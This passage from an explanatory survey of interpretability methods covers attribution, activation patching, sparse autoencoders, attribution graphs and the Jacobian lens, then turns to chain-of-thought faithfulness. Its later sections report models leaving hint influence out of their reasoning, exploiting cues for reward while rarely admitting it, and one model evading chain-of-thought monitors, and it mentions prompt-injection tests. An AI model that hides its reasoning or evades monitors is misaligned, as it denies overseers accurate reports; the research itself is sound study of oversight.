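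Mersha and Kalita report that their method gives more faithful explanations than its rivals for text and images. For text, their main quantitative test measured overlap with human rationales for film reviews, which DeYoung and colleagues would count as a measure of plausibility rather than faithfulness. They tested deletion only on images. The model's confidence dropped faster when they removed the patches their method scored highest (an average of 0.215 over the whole removal, against 0.237 for the best rival) and recovered faster when they added those patches to a blurred picture (0.617 against 0.567). They haven't yet tried the method on models that generate text.

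### Explaining long answers

Most of the experimental evidence so far comes from classifiers, many of them small. ERASER's measures assume a fixed set of labels, the random-weights studies used mainly image models, and Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks. A generative model can write hundreds of tokens in response to thousands, and a separate heat map for each output token would be unreadable. The probability of a whole answer is also tiny. If fifty tokens each have a probability of 0.8, their joint probability is about 1 in 70,000.

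Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, deal with this by scoring sentences instead of words. Their method explains which sentences in the supplied text led a model to write a given statement. It works much like LIME:

1. Delete a random half or so of the sentences, and repeat this 32 times or more.
2. Each time, calculate the probability p that the model would write the same statement, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
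3. Fit a linear formula that predicts these values from the sentences present, with a penalty that sets most scores to zero.

The penalty makes sense because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a 98-sentence text, which has over 10²⁹ possible subsets. Random deletion also helps when two sentences state the same fact. Removing only one changes little, but some runs remove both.

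Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small generative models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. They deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the statement fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on removing one sentence at a time, on gradients and on similarity of meaning. Average attention weights came close to ContextCite for Llama but did poorly for Phi.

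A sentence with a high score may have caused the model's statement without supporting it. If a model misreads "The museum no longer opens on Mondays" and writes that the museum opens on Mondays, ContextCite should give that sentence a high score, while a search for supporting evidence would find nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to check answers by giving Llama only the top-scoring sentences and asking whether its earlier answer followed from them. This separated right answers from wrong ones much better than showing it the whole text again. They also hid instructions in the text that were meant to hijack the answer, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. Both experiments tested whether the scores are useful for a real task with generative models, though the models were much smaller than today's leading ones.

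*IG-Lens* (2026) also applies to generative models, but it divides the credit for a token among layers instead of words. It uses integrated gradients on the hidden states, and the layers' shares are designed to add up exactly to the change in the token's probability from the baseline to the final layer. If "are" has a probability of 0.05 at the baseline, 0.20 after the lower half of the layers and 0.60 at the end, the lower half gets 0.15 and the upper half gets 0.40. This doesn't mean that "are" would lose 0.40 if the upper half worked differently. Testing that requires changing what those layers compute.

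## Internal interventions: patching, learned features and circuits

A researcher with access to a model's parameters can stop the calculation partway through, overwrite some of the numbers and let it continue. If the output changes, it depended on those numbers, which attention maps and probes can't show. But a hidden state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. The researcher has to choose which to overwrite, what to replace them with and how to describe the change, and each choice affects what the result means.

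### Copying a hidden state from one run to another

Activation patching copies a value from one run of a model into another. Suppose a researcher wants to find where GPT-2 holds the information that makes it rank "are" above "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". She needs a second text with the same number of tokens that reverses this ranking, such as "The key to the cabinets".

1. She runs the model on the original text and stores every hidden state. The logit difference between "are" and "is" is 1.8.
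2. She runs it on the altered text and gets −1.5.
3. She runs the altered text again, but replaces the last token's hidden state after layer 8 with the one from step 1. The later layers continue from there, and the difference is now 1.2.

The two texts are 3.3 apart, and restoring one hidden state recovered 2.7 of that:

recovered share = (1.2 − (−1.5)) / (1.8 − (−1.5)) = 2.7 / 3.3 ≈ 0.82

Repeating the third step for each token and layer gives a grid. These are some of its (invented) rows:

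| Where she restores the state | The | key(s) | to | the | cabinet(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 0 | 1.12 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |
| After layer 4 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
| After layer 8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.82 |
| After layer 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The useful information starts at "keys" and has mostly reached the last token by layer 8. In the first row, restoring "keys" is the same as running the model on "The keys to the cabinets". With two plural nouns, the difference is 2.2, higher than for the original text, so the share is above 1. The last row would look the same for any GPT-type model, because the model computes the logits from the last token's final hidden state alone, so we learn nothing new from a high share there.

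The researcher can also patch a smaller part, such as the output of one feed-forward network. Cirillo and colleagues did this with a network that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. They ran it on a recording of rain and inserted values from a run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Replacing the output of the first layer's feed-forward network raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the answer. Doing the same in the second or third layer also changed it. Patching any one of these layers was therefore sufficient to change the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that any of them was necessary.

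To test whether a part is necessary, researchers replace its output with zeros, an average over many texts, or a value from another text. Suppose a number is always between 9 and 11, and only the variation around 10 carries information. Setting it to 10 removes that information. Setting it to 0 does too, but it also gives the later layers a value they never received in training, which is the same problem as the broken sentence, but inside the model.

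Patching needs a separate run for every part. For GPT-2's 144 attention heads and five tokens, that makes 720 runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, with a formula that Cirillo and colleagues give:

estimated change = gradient × (new value − old value)

with the products added up over all the numbers in the patched part. The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate. If the logit difference rises by 1 per unit until a value reaches 1 and then levels off, moving the value from 0 to 2 changes the difference by 1, but the gradient at 0 predicts 2. Researchers can use the estimate to find promising places and then patch those properly.

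### Stronger than a probe, but not decisive

In the earlier example of a hidden state with two numbers, the probe relied on the first number, but the model's later layers used only the second. Patching would have revealed this. After "Beside the keys the cabinet", changing the first number leaves the logit difference at 1.8, while changing the second from +1 to −1 reverses it to −1.8.

But copying the whole hidden state replaces both numbers at once, so a recovered share of 0.82 shows that something in the state mattered, but not what. The choice of texts also limits the result, because swapping "keys" for "key" can't distinguish a model that tracks the subject from one that matches the first noun.

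Patching can also miss an important part of the model when another part compensates for its removal. Suppose attention head A contributes 1.5 to a logit difference of 1.8. Head B contributes nothing while A is intact but 1.3 when A's output is missing, so removing A only lowers the difference to 1.6.

| Removed | Logit difference | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | |
| A | 1.6 | 0.2 |
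| B | 1.8 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.3 | 1.5 |

When two attention heads can do the same job, removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant. Wang and colleagues found such backup heads in GPT-2 (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). When they disabled the heads that copied the right name to the end of a sentence, other heads took over part of the work. Removing heads in pairs helps, but 144 heads make 10,296 pairs, and testing pairs can still miss a backup that has its own backup.

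### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers would rather patch a single concept, such as "the subject is plural", than 768 numbers at once. Patching individual numbers is rarely a good substitute, because a network can store more concepts than it has numbers. Each concept is stored as a direction, meaning a pattern across many numbers. These directions overlap, so a single number may respond to several unrelated concepts.

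A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these directions. As Cirillo and colleagues describe it, an encoder turns a hidden state x into a longer list h, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from h:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The entries of h are the features. (In "feature attribution", the features are parts of the input. Here they are directions inside the model.) Training minimizes

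‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the features' values, multiplied by a chosen weight λ. Minimizing this second term tends to leave most features at zero.

For example, let the hidden state be (3, 4) and the directions be (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1), each of length 1. The first direction alone rebuilds the state exactly with a value of 5. The other two together also rebuild it exactly, with values of 3 and 4. The penalty is 5λ in the first case and 7λ in the second, so training favours the single feature. With λ = 0.1, though, the best value for that feature is 4.95 rather than 5, because the reduction adds 0.0025 to the error but lowers the penalty by 0.005. Minimising the objective therefore leaves some error even when a perfect reconstruction exists.

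Features don't come with names, so people, or increasingly other language models, label each one by reading the texts in which it has its highest values. If the top texts contain "keys", "doors" and "windows", the label might be "plural nouns", but it could also be "parts of a house" or "words ending in s". Testing the feature on "children", "planets" and "glass" would help decide between them. Testing a label only on the top texts is risky, because a feature may respond to plural nouns at its highest values and to something broader at the lower values that make up most of its activity. A labeller can reduce this risk by writing the label from one set of texts and using it to predict the feature's values on another, including texts where the feature is weak or absent.

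Steering tests a feature by changing its value and letting the model continue. Suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) is labelled "plural". Subtracting it ten times turns (3, 4) into (−3, −4), and with the word lists from the logit lens example, the readout switches from "are" to "is". In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest normal value, and the model described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction has something to do with the bridge, but weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use, where its value is never that high.

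Templeton and colleagues report that their autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's internal values. The unexplained part could be noise, or it could contain something the output depends on. Cirillo and colleagues also point out that an autoencoder may not learn the concept a researcher wants to study. For example, the model may have the concept of a plural subject even if none of the autoencoder's features corresponds to it.

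Simpler methods can perform some of the same tasks as sparse autoencoders. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to detect and steer concepts in two versions of Google's Gemma 2. Sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting concepts than a method that subtracts the average hidden state of texts without a concept from the average of texts with it. For steering, prompting the model worked best. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests in unfamiliar data better than probes restricted to a few autoencoder features.

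These rival methods require someone to choose the concept in advance, whereas an autoencoder may turn up a feature that nobody expected. That is a fair reason to use an autoencoder for exploration. But for someone who already has the concept and a few hundred labelled examples, the probe takes fewer resources and apparently works better.

### Attribution graphs

A set of labelled features shows what a model may represent, but not how one feature leads to another. A circuit is a group of connected parts that produces a particular behaviour, and an attribution graph is an attempt to map one for a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model, related to the sparse autoencoder, that predicts the output of the feed-forward networks from a large set of features. They substituted these features for the feed-forward networks and kept the attention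 weights fixed at their values from the original run. This makes the input to each feature a sum of separate contributions, each of which becomes a line in the graph.

To explain why a model predicts "are" rather than "is", the last step of such a graph might add 2.4 from a feature labelled "plural subject", −0.9 from one labelled "singular noun nearby" and 0.3 from an error node, for a total of 1.8. The error node stands for whatever the features failed to reproduce. Including it keeps the total correct and shows how much remains unexplained. A full graph is far too large to read, so researchers delete weak lines and group similar features by hand.

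Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to favour "Austin". The graph also had a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention matters more than the graph because it tested a prediction the graph implied.

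The substitute model in *Circuit Tracing* gave the same output as the original in only about half of cases, which is why the graphs need error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful ones captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas example therefore shows what the method can do when it works. Verb agreement might be a harder case, because holding the attention weights fixed leaves out why a head drew on "keys" rather than "cabinet". A graph could show that the information arrived without showing how the model selected the right noun.

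Several circuits can also fit the same behaviour. In the example with the backup head, a circuit with A but not B gives 1.8, and one with B but not A gives 1.6. Both favour "are", so each passes the test of reproducing the preference on its own. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied small networks trained on logical functions and found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, as well as several interpretations of a single circuit.

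An engineer may not need a unique circuit if the one she has predicts the effects of her changes, but she can rely on it only for changes like those she has tried. If she removes A because her circuit contains only B, the difference will be 1.6 and she will think she was right. If she then removes B as well, the difference will drop to 0.3, which she had no reason to expect from her experience with B alone.

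### A workspace of words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for hidden information that a model could put into words if asked. Their *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) borrows neuroscience's idea of a global workspace, a limited store whose contents become available to many brain processes at once. Anthropic invited three commentaries, published together in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

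The method is a relative of the logit lens. It starts with the Jacobian, a table that lists how much each number in a late hidden state changes when a number in an earlier one changes slightly. The researchers average this table over many texts, about 1,000 in the paper, and over later positions in each text. They then translate the result into words as usual:

readout = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the hidden state, J is the averaged table for its layer, and W is the model's list of numbers for each word. Suppose h is (3, −4), and later layers on average reverse the sign of the second number. With the earlier word lists, the logit lens favours "is". The Jacobian lens first turns the state into (3, 4), so it favours "are". The averaging is meant to keep effects that generally make a word more likely and drop those specific to one text. Because the table covers later positions, the lens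 can also detect a word the model might write several tokens later.

The J-space consists of the directions that this method assigns to words. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. Gurnee and colleagues ran several kinds of intervention on it in Claude models, which the commentaries describe:

- They inserted a concept and asked the model to report what they had inserted. It named the concept in most trials. The part of a concept's direction that lay outside the J-space didn't have this effect.
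- They swapped intermediate results. Replacing "ant" with "spider" in a question about legs changed the answer from 6 to 8.
- They replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. It then named the language as French and gave the old currency as the franc, but it kept writing in Spanish.
- They removed the most active J-space directions. Most basic abilities survived, while tasks that needed several steps of reasoning suffered.

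The third result is the most interesting for explanation because it separates two uses of what looks like the same information. It also suggests that the Jacobian lens is a poor tool for the running example. Anthropic's summary lists correct grammar among the things that don't involve the J-space. If the model's choice of "are" is routine processing, the reason for it may never appear among the words the lens shows.

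### What the commentators dispute

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models store intermediate results in a shared space and that the lens gives partial access to it. He considers a simpler explanation for some of the swaps. For a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, the directions for "France" and "Paris" might be so similar that changing the first also changes the second, without any intermediate step. If so, swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the country. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the country worked much better, which counts against this explanation.

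Nanda and two junior researchers got a different result when they repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swapping the answer always worked better, so their experiment doesn't support an intermediate step. He suspects the questions were too easy. They replicated the tests on several languages and on spelling mistakes, and found a weak effect in the test of verbal reports. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which he says may be due to their own errors or to a weaker model. These results are useful independent support for the method, but not yet for the whole account of how models reason.

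Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims about a model. The first is that it has some representations it can report and use flexibly. The second is that these representations also form a unified stream, in which earlier contents influence what comes next. The third is that they form a full workspace that sends the same information to many specialized modules. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim and only suggestive evidence for the second. The Jacobian lens selects directions because they have a large effect on later words, so we should expect them to be influential even if they have little else in common.

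The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, thought the work lacked evidence that information enters the workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing way. Gurnee and colleagues later added tests with ambiguous inputs, in which early layers represented both possibilities and the J-space quickly settled on one. The count of about 25 active words also fell to roughly six ideas, because several words often expressed the same idea. These additions strengthen the analogy, though a language model still lacks the brain's loops of self-sustaining activity. None of this settles whether Claude has experiences, as Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that tries the lens on an open model, also notes.

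### An audio model and a swapped recording

The original work covered text, code and images. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, looked for a similar middle-layer workspace in Qwen3-Omni, an open model that accepts sound. They used the plain logit lens, not the Jacobian lens, so they tested a related idea rather than replicating the original work.

Fan and colleagues' best example is a recording paired with a question about which president had to resign. The model's transcription of the clip was garbled, but the readouts at the audio positions included "water", "gate", "scandal", "president" and "Nixon". They admit that a failed transcription doesn't rule out that these words were spoken in the recording.

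A readout could favour the right answer for reasons unrelated to the sound, for instance because some words rank higher than others whatever the input. The researchers therefore kept the question and its four options exactly the same and changed only the recording. They used the real clip, another clip of the same category or silence, with a set of 140 clips. For each option, they took its best rank anywhere in a band of layers and all audio positions, and counted the highest-ranking option as the answer. These are the percentages correct, adjusted so that guessing gives 25%:

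| Layers | Real clip | Mismatched clip | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.0 | 31.8 | 38.0 |
| Middle | 40.0 | 32.2 | 21.8 |
| Late | 48.9 | 26.3 | 34.7 |

In the middle layers, the real clip's advantage over silence is 18.2 points, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the effect of the sound is easiest to separate there. But silence had fewer audio positions, and so fewer chances of a good rank. The mismatched clips are a fairer comparison because they had nearly as many positions as the real ones. The real clips' advantage over them is 9.2 points in the early layers, 7.8 in the middle and 22.6 in the late ones. The sound clearly influenced the readouts, but the middle layers have no special role in this comparison.

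Fan and colleagues also used patching. They took ten clips on which the model answered correctly with the sound and wrongly without it, and copied hidden states at the audio positions from the run with sound into the run without. Copying the early layers corrected all ten answers, copying the middle layers corrected nine, and copying the late layers corrected none. By the late layers, therefore, the model had already used the information from the audio positions. Copying the middle layers at the text positions also corrected nine answers, because the information had already spread there.

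In another experiment with 40 clips, they skipped one layer at a time. Skipping the first layer lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points, but skipping any one interior layer lowered it by no more than 10. They conclude that the network compensates for whichever interior layer is missing. As with heads A and B, this doesn't show that the model could do without all the interior layers at once.

### Reading the grid, the graph and the word list

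These methods supply better evidence than an attention map, but people still get the results through displays. A grid of recovered shares usually becomes a heat map. In the invented grid, "keys" has 0.70 after layer 4 and "cabinet" has 0.82 after layer 8. The two places hold much of the same information at different stages, so a reader who adds the shares gets a meaningless total of 152% of the effect.

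An attribution graph depends even more on its labels. The same graph for "are" looks like an account of English grammar if a feature is labeled "plural subject", and like an account of a shortcut if that feature is labeled "plural first noun". Finding out which label fits requires a text such as "Beside the keys the cabinet", where the first noun is plural but the subject is singular.

The Jacobian lens produces lists of words, which still need interpretation. When Claude received fabricated search results, its J-space contained "fake", "fraud" and "injection", although its answer didn't necessarily contain these words. Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of a prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack the model) on first reading the case, so the list gave him a hypothesis worth testing. He also expects many false positives, and notes that a word such as "reward" is ambiguous.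 Removing the words from the hidden states is an imperfect test. The model may behave differently just because it is less likely to write them, since its later text depends on what it has already written.

The model's vocabulary limits what can appear in a word list. Qwen has single tokens for several Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda and his co-workers found this and similar tokens in readouts for ambiguous English sentences. One such sentence was "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", which the model normally explained as a pun. In an example they selected, the model praised the egg's nutritional value after they steered it away from these tokens. Across 50 runs for each of several prompts, this steering reduced how often the model recognized puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay. A model without such tokens might go through the same process, but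 its word lists couldn't show it so directly.

There are also too many lists to read, one for each token and layer. Nanda suggests collecting the top ten words from every position and giving them to another language model, which could point out anything suspicious. That would save time, but the summary could add things that aren't in the lists, as GPT-3.5 did when it turned attribution scores into sentences. In the audio experiment, the correct answer's median rank was 2,297 out of 152,064 tokens, even with the real recording, so a display of the top ten would usually have left it out.

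Some of these results would be easy to turn into sound. The full grid for five tokens and 12 layers has 60 recovered shares, which would take six seconds to play at ten notes a second. A listener could hear the high notes move from the second token to the last. The labels and word lists are harder, because a pitch can represent how active the "fraud" feature is, but somebody still has to tell the listener what the note stands for.

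## Comparing a model's stated reasons with what changed its answer

Attribution scores and patching results need someone to interpret them, whereas a language model can write an explanation in ordinary sentences. If a user asks why the model continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", it will probably write that the subject is plural. The model generates this explanation as it generates any other text, without checking it against the attention heads and hidden states that led to "are". The explanation reads like a good one whether or not it is faithful, because the training text contains many explanations written by people.

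An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it, but reasoning written before the answer can, because each new token depends on the text so far. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought (CoT), and AI companies now train "reasoning models" to write long ones. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 also presented them as a way to make models interpretable. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

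### Adding a cue

To test written reasoning, researchers add something to the prompt that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Our example works as a multiple-choice question, with "is" as option A and "are" as option B:

1. A researcher asks the question, and the model chooses "are".
2. She adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" and asks again. The model chooses "is".
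3. She checks whether the reasoning from the second run mentions the professor.

Suppose the model wrote only that "is" agrees with "cabinet". An editor who knew about agreement attraction would believe this and look for a fault in the model's grammar, even though the professor changed the answer.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the prompt contained worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), accuracy dropped significantly when the bias favoured wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. The reasoning didn't mention the pattern in the examples.

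In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the model's reasoning instead of the question. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots, and recorded whether the answer changed. In one example, the answer clearly depended on the written steps. The question asked what percentage of a population owns at least four TVs, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly wrote 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67%, even though 7.2% was closer.

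This dependence varied a lot between tasks. For algebra problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% for three sets of school science questions. The model already got 96% of the easiest science questions right without reasoning. Using dots instead of reasoning didn't improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning barely reduced it, so the benefit seems to come from what the text means. On most tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues caution that a model may reach its answer first and still describe its reasons correctly, and that reasoning that affects the answer may be incomplete.

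### Rates for reasoning models

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the cue design to models trained to reason at length. When a cue had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When training led models to exploit such cues for reward, they acknowledged the cues less than 2% of the time.

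*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open models and 498 questions. Each cue suggested a wrong answer, and 10,276 answers changed to match the text cues below. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A second method first searched for words that suggested the cue, such as "professor", and sent only the remaining texts to a panel of three other models.

| Content of the cue | Changed answers | Acknowledged (Claude) | Acknowledged (word search first) |
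|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the prompt gives it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure, meaning the first two cues. But under the second method, the professor cue has the highest acknowledgement rate. The models evidently named the professor nearly every time, but often then gave other reasons for the answer. The rate differs by 43 points depending on whether acknowledgement is defined to include such cases.

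With Claude as the judge, the models' rates ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash, from ByteDance) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Size explains little of this range, since two models with 32 billion parameters got 56.3% and 81.0%. DeepSeek-R1 got 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests that the cues were more explicit and the judge more lenient than in Chen and colleagues' study, and that the model may have been updated in between. Because these rates depend on the cues and the judge, it would be a mistake to quote one as a property of the model alone.

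Whether a hint is helpful or harmful may also affect how often a model acknowledges it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, using 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The lower rate may be more relevant to ordinary prompts, since most of the information in them is meant to help.

Users who see only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for words related to the cue in 10,506 changed answers. In 55.4% of cases, these words appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. Young calls a similar gap suppression, which seems too strong to me because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Still, a company that shows only the answer hides most of these mentions from users.

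### Thirty mentions in a hundred

Suppose that 100 answers switch to the option a cue suggests, and the reasoning mentions the cue in 30 of them. If 10 of the 100 would have switched on a second run without the cue, the cue accounts for about 90 switches, and the reasoning could mention it in as many as a third of those (30 of 90). At either rate, someone who relied on the reasoning to find out what had affected the answer would usually miss the cue.

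We learn much less from the count about how the model reached the other 70 answers. The professor's opinion might have led the model to start its reasoning with "cabinet" instead of "keys", and the argument that followed might have led to "is". Or the opinion might have determined the answer directly, so that the reasoning made no difference. The rate would be 30% whether the first happened in 60 cases and the second in 10, or the reverse. We also can't conclude from the count that the model was concealing anything. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that unmentioned information can nudge individual choices during the reasoning while the text stays plausible, so its influence is hard to detect by looking for gaps in the logic.

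Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, therefore object to calling the 70 unfaithful. In their view many are merely incomplete, because any short text has to leave out part of a calculation spread over a whole network. To find out whether the reasoning carried the cue's influence, they combined prompts and reasoning from different runs. With p for the probability of the suggested answer,

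direct effect = p(cue, old reasoning) − p(no cue, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no cue, new reasoning) − p(no cue, old reasoning)

The old reasoning comes from a run without the cue, and the new reasoning comes from a run with it. If the three probabilities are 0.30 with the cue and the old reasoning, 0.55 with the new reasoning and no cue, and 0.10 with the old reasoning and no cue, the direct effect is 0.20 (0.30 − 0.10) and the indirect effect is 0.45 (0.55 − 0.10). Most of the cue's influence would then pass through the reasoning text, even if that text never mentions the professor.

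For the professor cue, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models and all three datasets they tested. When a tag contained the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. These results are evidence against the idea that reasoning never affects the answer when it doesn't mention the cue. However, the model they used to detect mentions was unreliable (36% precision, 31% recall), so some of the "unmentioned" cues were probably mentioned. The results of two of their other tests held when they repeated them on texts without any of the cue's words.

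They also sampled the reasoning many times and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the cue. If 3 of 10 samples do, the chance is 0.30 for one sample and 1 − 35/210, or 0.83, for four. For Google's gemma-3-4b and the professor cue, the chance reached about 0.9 with 16 samples, but for the other two types of cue it hardly rose in the small models. Zaman and Srivastava take this contrast as a sign of incompleteness rather than luck. I'm not convinced, because different per-sample rates could also produce the contrast. A 13% chance per sample grows to 89% over 16 samples, while a 0.5% chance grows to only 8%. Users also normally read only one sample.

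The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete reasoning matters more to researchers who want to know how the model works than to a loan applicant whose nationality changed the decision. If the model's stated reasoning mentions only her income, she can't contest the use of her nationality, even if every sentence of that reasoning contributed to the refusal.

### When the model needs to write things down

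A model can use a cue as simple as "the answer is A" without writing anything. A difficult task may require intermediate results, which a model can store in the text it writes. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave a model clues to maths problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to puzzles that the model couldn't solve without written steps.

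With clues of the second kind, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs. A run counted as a failure only if the model neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of using it. If the clue was "7 + 8 × 2", a model could write that it had dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7, and the run wouldn't count as a failure. When METR required a mention of the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even with hard clues. The result therefore supports using the text to see what a model is computing, but not trusting its account of where the numbers came from. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them disclose that reliance more often.

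For many purposes, it is enough to detect that a model used a clue. METR gave another model only the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and it correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Even with these good rates, false alarms would outnumber correct detections if clue use were rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others.

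Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found much the same in 11 newer models. All of them followed simple cues without disclosing it, and did so 3 to 38 percentage points more often than their baseline error rate would explain. With cues that needed a calculation, the excess was at most 5 points, and models that used such a cue generally wrote out the steps. Some models may have been unable to work out the harder cues. Dhoot also found that models often wrote down steps they didn't need to, which helps monitoring for now, but further training could stop them from doing this.

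The tasks that require written steps also vary by model. In Dhoot's tests, most models needed written steps to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. As models improve, reasoning that once had to appear in the text can take place in the hidden states.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour, here from its chain of thought. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. According to the model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decrease is "substantial" and occurs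 at most output lengths.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid coded reasoning in ordinary text, and suggests that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits METR's results, but it is reassuring only if that group of tasks stays small. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate findings like these about its own product, but so far they are one developer's assessment of one model.

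### Sentences as a display

Sentences are the easiest display to understand, since the reader doesn't need a colour scale or a rule for turning numbers into notes. They are also the easiest to mistake for the model's computation. A chain of thought is often in the first person and proceeds in steps that a person might take, so it looks like a transcript of the calculation in a way that a coloured chart does not.

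Readers also can't tell from a sentence alone how it was produced. "The word 'keys' mattered most" could come from a template filled in with attribution scores, or the model could have generated it when asked about itself. Only the template version reports a quantity that somebody computed.

Lanham and colleagues' method of cutting the reasoning short does supply a quantity that can be played as sound. Suppose a chain of thought has four sentences, and the probability of the final answer is 0.30 before the first sentence, then 0.32, 0.35, 0.90 and 0.92 after each one. If each value sets the pitch of a note, the pitch jumps at the third sentence, where the answer was largely settled. If all five notes were high, the model would have favoured that answer before it wrote any reasoning. Neither tune would reveal the professor's influence, because every note comes from the same prompt. A listener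 would need to compare the tune with one from a run without the cue.

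## Experiments with people who use explanations

Researchers run several kinds of experiment to find out whether explanations help the people who read them. Some ask participants to predict a model's output. Others have participants answer questions with a model's advice, and measure how often they answer correctly or how often they follow bad advice. In auditing games, investigators search for a behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model.

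### Predicting the model's output

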